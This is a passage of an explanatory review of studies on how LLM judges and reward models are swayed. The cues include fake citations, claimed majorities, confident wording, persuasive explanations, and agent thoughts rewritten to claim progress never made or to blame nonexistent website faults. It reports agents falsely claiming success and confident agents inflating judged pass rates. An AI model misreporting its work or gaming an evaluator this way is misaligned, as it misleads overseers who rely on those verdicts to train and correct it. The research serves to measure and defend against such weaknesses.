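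The study also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The claimed majority biased five of them, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the language-model judges. The original model changed about 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the two models built on it changed 26 and 27. A model can therefore lose resistance to a claim when a developer turns it into a specialised judge, although the study doesn't identify which part of the conversion causes this.

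The researchers added invented citations to answers to make them more persuasive, but the citations had the opposite effect. A typical typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when only the worse answer had one, and 41% when only the better answer had one. Citations on the better answer also biased the 2026 language-model judges. Distrusting a fake source is reasonable, and some of these citations were implausible, so it is unclear whether the judges would also penalise real ones.

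A judge that can check the facts can still be swayed by a false claim. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected a database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false note, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work, and it still marked the transfer as failed. The note was outside the work under review, though, where the writer of an answer normally can't add text.

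### Confident and hedged wording

An answer can imply that it is right by sounding sure. Reward models respond to this, but mostly by penalising doubt. In an early test, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human annotators showed a similar bias in the preference data, disfavouring hedges but not favouring confident phrases.

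Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of a stated confidence score by appending a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to identical responses. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the high score, even when the original dataset had marked the response as the worse of its pair.

Newer reward models still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a major ranking of reward models at the time. They put a short expression of doubt before right and wrong answers to four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. When only the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing between the two fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The top-ranked model's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46%, slightly below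 chance.

A hedge should slightly lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. On grade-school maths, however, the top-ranked model scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one more than 99% of the time. The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether a reward model could solve the problem. On the maths questions whose answers they ranked wrongly, the four newer models still scored the correct answer higher without a hedge at least 99% of the time.

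Fein and colleagues also moved the claim from the answer to the question. They selected questions that each reward model normally got right and had the user suggest a wrong answer. Between 24% and 63% of the time, the models then favoured the response that agreed with the user.

Ordinary language-model judges can also penalize hedging, even when they are given the correct answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, 90.1% with a confident phrase and only 47.8% with a hedge. Hedging made the judge stricter with wrong answers too, cutting the share it accepted from 53.2% to 12.8%. Llama 3 70B was much steadier, accepting 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8% of the correct answers in the same three forms. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answers were correct, whatever the phrasing.

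In most of these tests a plain statement did best, so writers gain little by adding emphatic language. They gain much more by leaving out an honest admission of doubt, and a judge can't tell that it is missing. The effect on trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary training with a reward model made stated confidence less accurate, but *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, cites an earlier study in which training on human feedback made numerical confidence more accurate.

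### Whether the effects would change a pass or fail

In the code experiment, a one-line claim in a comment changed many verdicts. The formula that links FPR to flips implies that at least 15% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct rejections and 29% of Llama 3.1 70B's became acceptances. Half of the programs were correct, and the comment did not improve any of them. It would still raise the apparent pass rate from 63% to 72% with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 37% to 62% with Llama.

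The maths results are harder to translate into changed verdicts, because Hwang and colleagues report only average scores. An average rise of an eighth of a point could mean that every score rose by that much, which would change the verdict only for solutions just below the pass mark. It could also mean that one solution in eight gained a full point, which would change more verdicts if most scores were well below the pass mark.

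The probabilities that typed decision models return suggest that most cues change a verdict mainly when the model is unsure. Across most of the tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 30% of the verdicts that a model gave with less than 60% confidence flipped, compared with 3% of those it gave with more than 90%. Unlike most cues, citations added to the better answer also flipped confident verdicts.

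It is unclear how far the newest judges have improved. The 2026 language-model judges largely ignored claimed majorities, but such claims were already among the weakest appeals in the maths experiment. The study also didn't test a bare claim that the answer is correct, which had a much larger effect on code judges.

When the worse answer came with a claim that people preferred it, or with a fake citation, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts. A benchmark that records only the winner would miss these shifts, but they would change the policy's reward in a training run that uses the probability as the reward.

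## Experiments that change only the reasoning around a fixed answer or action

A developer can delete a sentence that vouches for an answer without losing anything the judge needs, but deleting the reasoning may remove the only record of how a model reached its answer or why an agent clicked a button. Three experiments from 2026 kept the answer or the actions fixed and changed only the reasoning the judge saw. Cai and colleagues used answers to questions about images. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, used factual and mathematical questions and showed judges the long reasoning a model had written before answering. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used web-browsing agents and rewrote the thoughts they record before each action.

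### How many more wrong answers judges accept

The image questions covered medical scans, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. Cai and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended thinking. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini then answered these questions and wrote three kinds of explanation, each 80 to 100 words long. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning it wrote together with its answer. The *plain* explanation is a justification it wrote afterwards. The *persuasive* explanation is a rewrite of the chain of thought that keeps the evidence and adds one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as storytelling, compliments or threats.

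The averages for the 14 judges were:

| Explanation | FPR | Rise in FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 76.7% |
| Plain | 70.3% | 12.7 points | 87.4% |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 13.8 points | 88.3% |
| Persuasive | 70.1% | 12.5 points | 87.4% |

FPR rose most in the eight open models, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, by about 20 points with each kind of explanation. It rose by 4 to 13 points in four of the six proprietary models and fell in the other two. GPT-5.4 mini's FPR had little room to rise, because the model already accepted 82% of its own wrong answers without an explanation.

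Of the wrong answers that a judge had labelled "definitely incorrect", 23% were relabelled "definitely correct".

The result doesn't depend on one model's way of writing. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations, the average FPR still rose by 12.4 points. When Gemini supplied both the answers and its own reasoning, the FPR of eight judges rose from 57.8% to 70.5%. The main figures may underestimate the effect in ordinary use, because the judges saw the answer and the explanation in separate, labelled fields, while most chatbot answers combine them. When Cai and colleagues merged the two into a single response for six open judges, the explanation raised the rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the original format.

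Tu and colleagues tested much longer reasoning. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, answered 500 questions from each of four collections. Judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with all the reasoning behind it. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without any reasoning of their own.

The paper gives false acceptances as a share of all answers, so they have to be divided by the share of answers that were wrong to give an FPR. Here are six of the ten judges on Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions, where Qwen3-8B's answers were right only 23.2% of the time:

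| Judge | FPR, answer only → with reasoning | TPR, answer only → with reasoning | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | −0.89 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% | −0.62 | −0.13 |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | −0.71 | −0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | +0.16 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | +0.65 | −0.09 |
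| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | +1.02 | −0.29 |

The first three are among the models that Tu and colleagues call weak judges, and they accepted far more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Qwen3-8B switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it in 34% of all its verdicts. It had correctly rejected only 38.6% of the answers before it saw the reasoning, so it reversed about 88% of its correct rejections.

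A judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it accepts more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of a set of grade-school maths problems, then judged its own solutions. Its judgments were right 75% of the time when it saw only the answers and 95% of the time when it also saw the reasoning, because it stopped rejecting correct answers. But the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12 of 30 to 26 of 30.

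But the effect varies a good deal between runs. In a second set of Natural Questions answers from Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised the same judge's FPR only from 42% to 49%, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's from 68% to 52%. Tu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They used this second set to test whether models favour their own reasoning, and found no sign that they do. Qwen3-8B accepted 49% of its own wrong answers both when it judged them straight after writing them and when it acted as an outside judge.

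### Judges that know better

Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even on questions they can usually answer themselves. Cai and colleagues tested this with 70 easy image questions, for which GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers and arguments to support them. The judges got 93% of these questions right when they answered directly, but persuasive explanations raised their average false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, from 16% to about 23%. The rate rose for 11 of the 14 judges.

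The clearest case is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It answered all the easy questions correctly, so its FPR would have been zero if it had worked out its own answer and accepted only exact matches, as Zhou recommends. As an ordinary judge, it accepted 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 20% with one, so its verdicts didn't always depend on the answer it was able to find. Knowing the answer does give some protection, since explanations had a smaller effect on the easy questions than on the harder ones, even after allowing for the lower starting FPR.

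Two judges didn't become more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false positive rate fell from 38.5% to 32.3% with a plain explanation, a difference of six answers out of 96. Its criterion rose by only 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of supporting explanation and with generic filler, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on its judgments.

The reason might be that Gemini 3.1 Pro did more reasoning of its own. Cai and colleagues set every judge to its lowest available reasoning level, which was "low" for Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. They didn't test Pro at other levels. But making six open judges reason before their verdicts reduced the average effect of a plain explanation only from 0.14 to about 0.12 on the 0–1 scale.

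The other exception is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose FPR fell from 72% to 61%. Unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro, it became clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising by 0.50. More than half of that gain also appeared when the explanation was generic filler, so the argument can't account for all of it. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, a plain explanation raised Luna's FPR from 25.0% to 29.2%, and Pro's only from 7.5% to 9.2%. Luna's apparent immunity therefore seems specific to the first set of questions.

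Tu and colleagues report a more hopeful result for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they class as strong judges based on size and on how well they answer questions. On Natural Questions, all three accepted fewer wrong answers after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew about three quarters of its false acceptances and made almost no new ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence and find the errors in it.

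This is less impressive because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted fewer right answers, 56% with the reasoning compared with 91% without it. By the signal-detection formulas, the three strong judges became stricter but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The measure of that separation, d′, fell for all ten judges, though the falls for the strong judges are small and could be chance, with only 116 right answers. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% mainly because it became stricter and most of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 77%.

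The strong judges may still have found real errors in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and then counted them against right answers as well as wrong ones. A model can reach a right answer by flawed reasoning, and Tu and colleagues point out that current reasoning models learn mostly from whether their final answers are correct, which does little to keep the steps sound.

The strong judges accepted far more wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning. GPT-4o's FPR rose from 17% to 87%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 63%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's own from 18% to 94%. A change of criterion can't explain this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted fewer right answers, with its TPR falling from 92% to 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with d′ falling from 2.6 to 0.4 and from 2.5 to 0.7, respectively.

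This result is much worse than the one for image questions, where explanations left discriminability about the same on average. One difference is that the judges in the image experiment had little discriminability to lose, and could answer only about half of the main questions themselves. They could also still look at the picture, which limited how much the explanations could sway them. Judges of short factual answers had only their own memory to check several paragraphs of confidently recalled claims.

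*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. In the study, 15 models judged one another's full solutions to more than 4,000 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. When stronger models wrote the solutions, judges rejected fewer of the wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of the right ones. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict, so the weakness isn't limited to judges that answer immediately.

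The judges in that study always saw the whole solution, so its results can't separate the difficulty of the answer from the persuasiveness of the reasoning. The figures from Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning matters more. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the answers, they accepted a smaller share of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's. DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers were harder to reject than Qwen3-8B's only when the judges also saw the reasoning.

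### Reports of progress that never happened

A model judging an agent has more to check than one judging a factual answer, because the record shows what the agent did. At each step, the agents in *Gaming the Judge* saw the web page, wrote a thought and took an action. The study used 800 of these records from 659 tasks, such as finding a hotel or filling in a form. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the thoughts, using only what the agent could have known at each step, and left the actions and screenshots unchanged.

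It used five strategies. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident and competent or slow and careful. The other three added misleading content. The agent described progress it hadn't made, blamed website faults that hadn't occurred, or quietly redefined the task so that its actions seemed to fit.

Nine models that can read images judged the records. Invented progress raised the false positive rate most, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and for GLM-4.1V, a small open model. Confident style typically added 5 to 10 points, and careful style added the least. The increase of "up to 90%" in the study's summary is relative. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from 29% to about 56%, and 42% of its correct rejections changed to acceptances.

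In one run, the user wanted a hot-spring package starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the mistake when given the agent's original thoughts. When given rewritten thoughts stating that the agent had selected the correct date, Gemini judged the run a success, although the record still included the click on 31 March. The study also found that some judges rewarded thorough effort on unfinished tasks. In another case, the judge accepted an agent's excuse for sending a contact form when its task was to find a hotel.

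Invented claims of progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points when it judged from screenshots, and by 17.5 points when it read text captions instead. Trouble reading images therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

There is some doubt about the labels because GPT-5 decided whether the agent had succeeded in 500 of the records. One person checked 50 runs and agreed with GPT-5 on all 50, but the scores reported for other models in the same check imply that at most four of those runs were successes. The check is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 labels a success as a failure. Such mistakes would inflate every false positive rate in the study, though they matter less for the comparison between original and rewritten thoughts.

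Real agents choose their own words, so the study also compared two live agents. Both ran on GPT-5 mini and attempted 50 tasks. One was told to report problems faithfully, and the other to sound confident and describe any problem as minor. They succeeded about equally often, but the judges gave the confident agent a substantially higher success rate. GLM-4.1V overestimated that agent's true rate by 19.6 points, and GPT-4o by 22.9 points.

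Those two figures combine the effect of confidence with the judge's general leniency, which raises honest agents' pass rates too. At GPT-4o's error rates on the unaltered records, the pass rate would be about 22 points too high for an agent that succeeded on 20% of its tasks and about 10 points too high for one that succeeded on half. The tone of the thoughts may also have affected what the agents did, so the study relies on the rewritten records for its main result.

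Agents also falsely claim success without being told to. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied runs from a benchmark that determines the outcome independently of what the agent says. In runs where the agent failed but claimed to have finished, confident assertions systematically misled model judges.

### Why ordinary accuracy didn't predict resistance

Before the rewriting, *Gaming the Judge* found similar F1 scores for the nine judges of web agents, from 0.81 to 0.88. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded. But the judges' false positive rates ranged from 6% to 42%.

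F1 can hide such a difference because it lets a lenient judge make up for false acceptances by missing fewer successes. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both scored about 0.85:

| Judge | F1 | FPR | TPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | 80% | 2.4 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | 84% | 2.0 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | 92% | 1.9 | −0.41 |

The last two columns are calculated from the FPR and TPR. They show that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished successful runs from failed ones about equally well on the original records, but GPT-4o had a much lower threshold for accepting a run.

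Leniency makes a judge easier to mislead. If the apparent support for failed runs follows a bell curve, a lenient judge's threshold for passing a run is closer to the middle of the curve, where most failed runs are, so the same increase in support pushes more of them over the threshold. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27 points, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations. The same shift would have raised o4-mini's rate by only 14 points.

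But that accounts for only part of the difference. A shift of 0.7 would have raised Claude Sonnet 4's FPR by 23 points, but invented progress raised it by only about 7.5 points, and o4-mini's by about the same. These two judges must have given less weight to the thoughts or more to the screenshots. Ordinary test scores don't show this difference, which appears only when someone falsifies the thoughts. When an agent reports honestly, its thoughts and the screenshots mostly agree, so a judge that relies on the thoughts reaches the same verdict as one that checks the screenshots.

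### What the added text has to contain

Cai and colleagues used two controls to find out which property of an explanation changes the verdict. Generic filler slightly lowered the average false positive rate (FPR), from 57.6% to 54.5%. A chain of thought from a different question of the same type lowered the FPR to 25.5% and the true positive rate (TPR) to 46.0%, and made all 14 judges stricter.

So judges do respond to the content of an explanation. They were less likely to accept an answer when the explanation didn't support it, and this affected right answers as much as wrong ones, since d′ again stayed almost the same. A small language model that estimates whether one text implies another gave similar results. The average probability that the explanation implied the answer was 0.70 for plain explanations, 0.60 for persuasive ones and 0.49 for chains of thought, but 0.03 for the mismatched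 text and 0.002 for the filler. But among the three types that raised acceptance, the chain of thought had the lowest probability and the largest effect. Some support for the answer seems necessary, but more support didn't lead to more acceptances.

The amount of rhetoric made no measurable difference to false acceptances. Three models rated the amount of persuasive language in each explanation from 1 to 5, and agreed closely on which techniques used the most. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between these ratings and the rise in FPR was 0.00. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, raised the FPR by 15.2 points, and a technique that simply packs in information, rated the least rhetorical, raised it by 14.4 points.

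This null result is limited because the average ratings ran only from about 1.8 to 3.0 and every persuasive text kept the evidence from the original reasoning. The experiment shows only that rhetoric adds nothing to an explanation that already supports the answer. Rhetoric may still have an effect when no such explanation exists, since the appeals that Hwang and colleagues added to faulty maths solutions raised some scores slightly.

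Agents' thoughts allow a more direct comparison, because the judges saw the same runs with thoughts rewritten in a more impressive style and with thoughts that claimed invented progress. The invented progress misled the judges several times more. On image questions, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges choosing between two answers were 40.6–59.0% less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence because the answers themselves differ, but it also suggests that judges reward specific detail.

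Judges may still respond to the appearance of careful thought. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases imitating reflection significantly changed the verdicts of models that reason at length. In *Gaming the Judge*, however, the slow, careful style had the smallest effect of the five strategies. The two studies used different judges and material, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

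Tu and colleagues tried to separate the fluency of reasoning from its factual accuracy. Into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions they inserted four true statements that had nothing to do with the question, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. They then replaced some or all of these with false versions. The table gives the share of *all* answers that each judge accepted, when 44.8% of the answers were right:

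| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | True statements at start | True statements at end | False statements at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that fluent reasoning is a large part of what misleads judges. The irrelevant statements removed the reasoning's entire effect on Qwen3-8B, but only when they came first. False statements usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them didn't reliably increase the effect.

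Stricter verdicts aren't necessarily better, though. When the reasoning began with irrelevant facts, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all of the correct ones. Like the mismatched explanations for image questions, the inserted facts made the reasoning seem to support the answer poorly, so the judges rejected the answer.

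The three experiments are consistent with a simple explanation, that a judge treats claims in the text as facts unless something about them looks wrong. A chain of thought contains the claim that one line on a chart ends above another, and an agent's thought contains the claim that it has chosen the right date. If these claims were true, the answer or the run would deserve to pass. Compliments and threats contain no such claim, so they add little. The explanation also fits the code experiment by Moon and colleagues, where a comment declaring the program correct had a large effect and a comment crediting it to an expert had almost none.

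It also means that reasoning may be no more persuasive than other added text. That one-line comment raised false acceptances about as much as a full explanation did for image questions. None of the three experiments compared a bare claim of correctness with a full explanation of the same answer, so we don't know how much the reasoning steps contribute.

### When reasoning helps the judge

Honest reasoning can help a judge. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the agents' original thoughts from the records, most judges recognised fewer real successes, probably because a list of clicks is hard to interpret without knowing what they were for. The largest drop was about 13 points of TPR, for o4-mini. The judges' acceptances didn't become noticeably more reliable. Assuming o4-mini's acceptances were equally reliable in both conditions, its d′ was about 2.4 with the thoughts and 2.1 without them.

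Whether this kind of text helps or does harm therefore depends on whether it is true. A judge can safely rely on it only if it has good reason to trust the writer or checks the statements against something else. It has no good reason to trust an agent that is rewarded for winning its approval.

Putting the evidence in front of a judge makes an answer easier to check, but the judge may still not check it. On questions about everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the candidate answer, which should have made a wrong answer easier to spot. A plain explanation had already raised the average false positive rate of 12 judges from 27.0% to 42.5%, and the box raised it further, to 49.7%. The judges seem to have taken the box as more support for the answer.

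The image still helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank image for 11 judges, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. Without the original image, the judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that came alone and 63% of those with a plain explanation. For right answers, the figures were 46% and 70%. The explanation took the place of the missing evidence, and it raised acceptance almost equally for right and wrong answers.

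Clear criteria may matter as much as visible evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revise their own work, with a separate model judging from the transcript whether each revision was an improvement. On one task, the judge accepted 40% of the revisions that had made the work worse. On another, the agent had to build a web page that met five listed requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The agent kept polishing the page after all five were met, and the judge correctly rejected those edits as no improvement. The agent itself accepted every one of them, though it could see the same requirements. The two tasks also differ in ways other than how easy they are to check, but on the web page task the judge could reach a verdict without relying on the writer's account, which judges of factual answers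 usually can't do.

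## Why judges yield or resist: tests of prior belief and of the reasons they give

A judge might accept a derivation of 205 because it can't work out the right answer, because its own reasoning continues from what it has just read, or because it treats whatever a text states as true unless something looks wrong. Any explanation also has to cover why judges sometimes reject an answer even when the evaluator has told them it is correct.

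### What each explanation predicts

Arguments can sway judges even on questions they can answer by themselves, so ignorance alone does not explain why judges yield. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested answered 93% of the easy image questions correctly, but they still accepted more wrong answers when those answers came with persuasive explanations.

Developers train language models to predict what follows a given text, so a judge may be continuing what it reads. After a derivation that leads to 205, agreement is a likely continuation. If this explanation is right, an argument should work even on problems the judge can solve, but should stop working if the judge writes its own answer before using the candidate. Zhou's judge, which could solve most of the problems, fit this pattern. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt merely told it to solve each problem before scoring the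 candidate, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the candidate still in view. Part of that improvement may come from extra room to reason, because the scoring judge's verdict format left little.

If judges trust claims by default, a bare claim should have much of the effect of a full derivation, and a warning that the source may be wrong should make them check the evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested such a warning. GPT-4.1's accuracy at assigning items to categories fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the accompanying metadata included a wrong label from an earlier judgment. With a warning, accuracy didn't fall, but with step-by-step reasoning it still fell by 5.5 points. The metadata also changed in other ways, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

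*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges an incomplete record to help them find out-of-date documents. They then missed some documents that they had caught from the texts alone. Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these again when the prompt gave the record less authority or warned that it was incomplete, but their false alarms also returned to about the same level as without the record. The two judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing both in each case. This looks like default trust, although a judge has better reason to trust a record from the evaluator than an argument from the writer of an answer.

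### Judges that overrule the reference

Default trust can't fully explain how judges behave, because they often disregard the reference answer, the most authoritative claim they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges questions from four collections and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. In one example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge should then pass a candidate answer that names Joyce John II and fail one that names Buffon, which requires little more than comparing the answer with the reference.

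Many judges couldn't do it. The table shows their accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. A random swap takes an answer of the same type from another question, and a plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

| Judge | Original → random swap | Original → plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
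| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Half of the candidates matched the swapped reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. A judge that ignored the reference and used its own knowledge would score close to zero. Most failures were rejections of matching candidates. Llama scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the reference.

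Judges resisted the reference more where they probably held firmer beliefs. They graded less accurately on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, and less accurately when the swapped-in name was famous than when it was obscure. Lee and colleagues also took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and made its wrong answer the reference. The judge graded about as accurately against its own answer as against the original reference, which contradicted it. This suggests that judges hold their answers weakly on questions they get wrong and will go along with either reference. Lee and colleagues instead took the result as evidence that judges follow a reference that agrees with their beliefs, but that doesn't explain why the judge followed the original reference just as well.

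Lee and colleagues also conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. That is fair for model size, since some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection, and it presumably knows at least as much science as GPT-4o. A judge with strong beliefs can therefore still follow its instructions. Training a model to reason seems to help, based on the two Qwen3 versions, but asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A more direct instruction reduced it to 34.1.

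A judge can be right to reject an absurd reference, since real references contain mistakes. Rejection is a fault when the reference is correct and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

### Judges that score agreement as quality

Judges' prior beliefs can also determine how persuasive they rate an argument, even though persuasiveness is a separate question from truth. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, some subjective, some harmful and some misinformation. In one example, a model gave a 1 to the statement that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and a 6 to the statement that it cannot. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither offers an argument.

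Adding the negation to harmful claims raised their average score by 0.78 points for Qwen3 4B, 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and 2.51 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some bare assertions that matched a model's trained beliefs scored 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2. None of Zahraei and colleagues' four prompts removed the bias on harmful claims and misinformation, even though one told the judge to rate rhetoric regardless of agreement.

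Because true statements may really be more persuasive, the researchers invented a person, Soriel Anvik, about whom there is no truth to know. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of the bare claim that he is honest rose from 1 to 6, and its ratings of strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training another copy on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. These are the extreme cases, and the average shifts were mostly between 1 and 2 points. The training was also unusually heavy, with 40 passes through the praise and 500 through the criticism. Still, the experiment shows that training on claims about a subject can change how a model rates arguments about it.

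The models' prior beliefs also affected their verdicts in the same group's tests of essay marking, debate judging and fact-checking. When a document supported a piece of misinformation, Gemma 2 9B overrode the document 90% of the time, GPT-4o mini 39% and OLMo 3 7B 19%. Users would often want a fact-checker to do this. Relying on prior beliefs is harder to defend in essay marking, because Gemma took an average of 3.4 points off well-written essays when they reached the harmful conclusion.

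### The reasons judges give

Judges usually don't name what swayed them, so a reader can't use their stated reasons to tell which verdicts to discount. Marioriyad and colleagues, whose expert labels had swayed GPT-4o, also labelled one answer in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer to an everyday question 72% of the time when that answer was dated 2025 and 42% when it was dated 1950. Its stated reasons concerned qualities such as clarity and completeness, and neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any condition. However, the required format put the choice before the reason, so the reason could only justify a choice the judge had already written down.

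The follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, covered six judges and six kinds of label. On everyday questions, two of the judges often mentioned the date, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Swapping the dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively. On creative writing, they mentioned the date in only 0% and 5% of their reasons, but their choices moved nearly as much.

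A label can also appear in a judge's reasons without having much effect on its choices. The author's ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen3's reasons on everyday questions, but swapping that label moved its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who searched the reasons for signs of bias would therefore miss most of the effect of dates and might report an ethnic bias that barely exists.

Judges' explanations are more likely to mention cues that sound like good reasons. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but didn't acknowledge being influenced by a claim that an answer had been refined. Judges' prior beliefs also appear in the reasons they give. Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning behind high scores for bare assertions. In 88% of cases, the model noted that the statement gave no evidence but still scored it highly, for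 example because it was generally accepted. In another 11%, it appealed vaguely to scientific support that the statement didn't contain.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept pairs of summaries fixed and changed the labels identifying the kind of system that wrote them. The judges' explanations, as well as their rankings, shifted substantially towards the labels. They also measured changes in the explanation when the verdict stayed the same, which a test of verdicts alone would miss.

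All these cues are labels or short claims, which are easy to search for. A judge's stated reasons are even less informative when the cue is a full derivation. A judge that accepts 205 because of the derivation will probably praise the derivation, as it should when a derivation is sound.

### What judges' activations contain

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as which of two answers people preferred. If the probe is right when the judge's verdict is wrong, the judge's activations contained useful information that the verdict didn't reflect.

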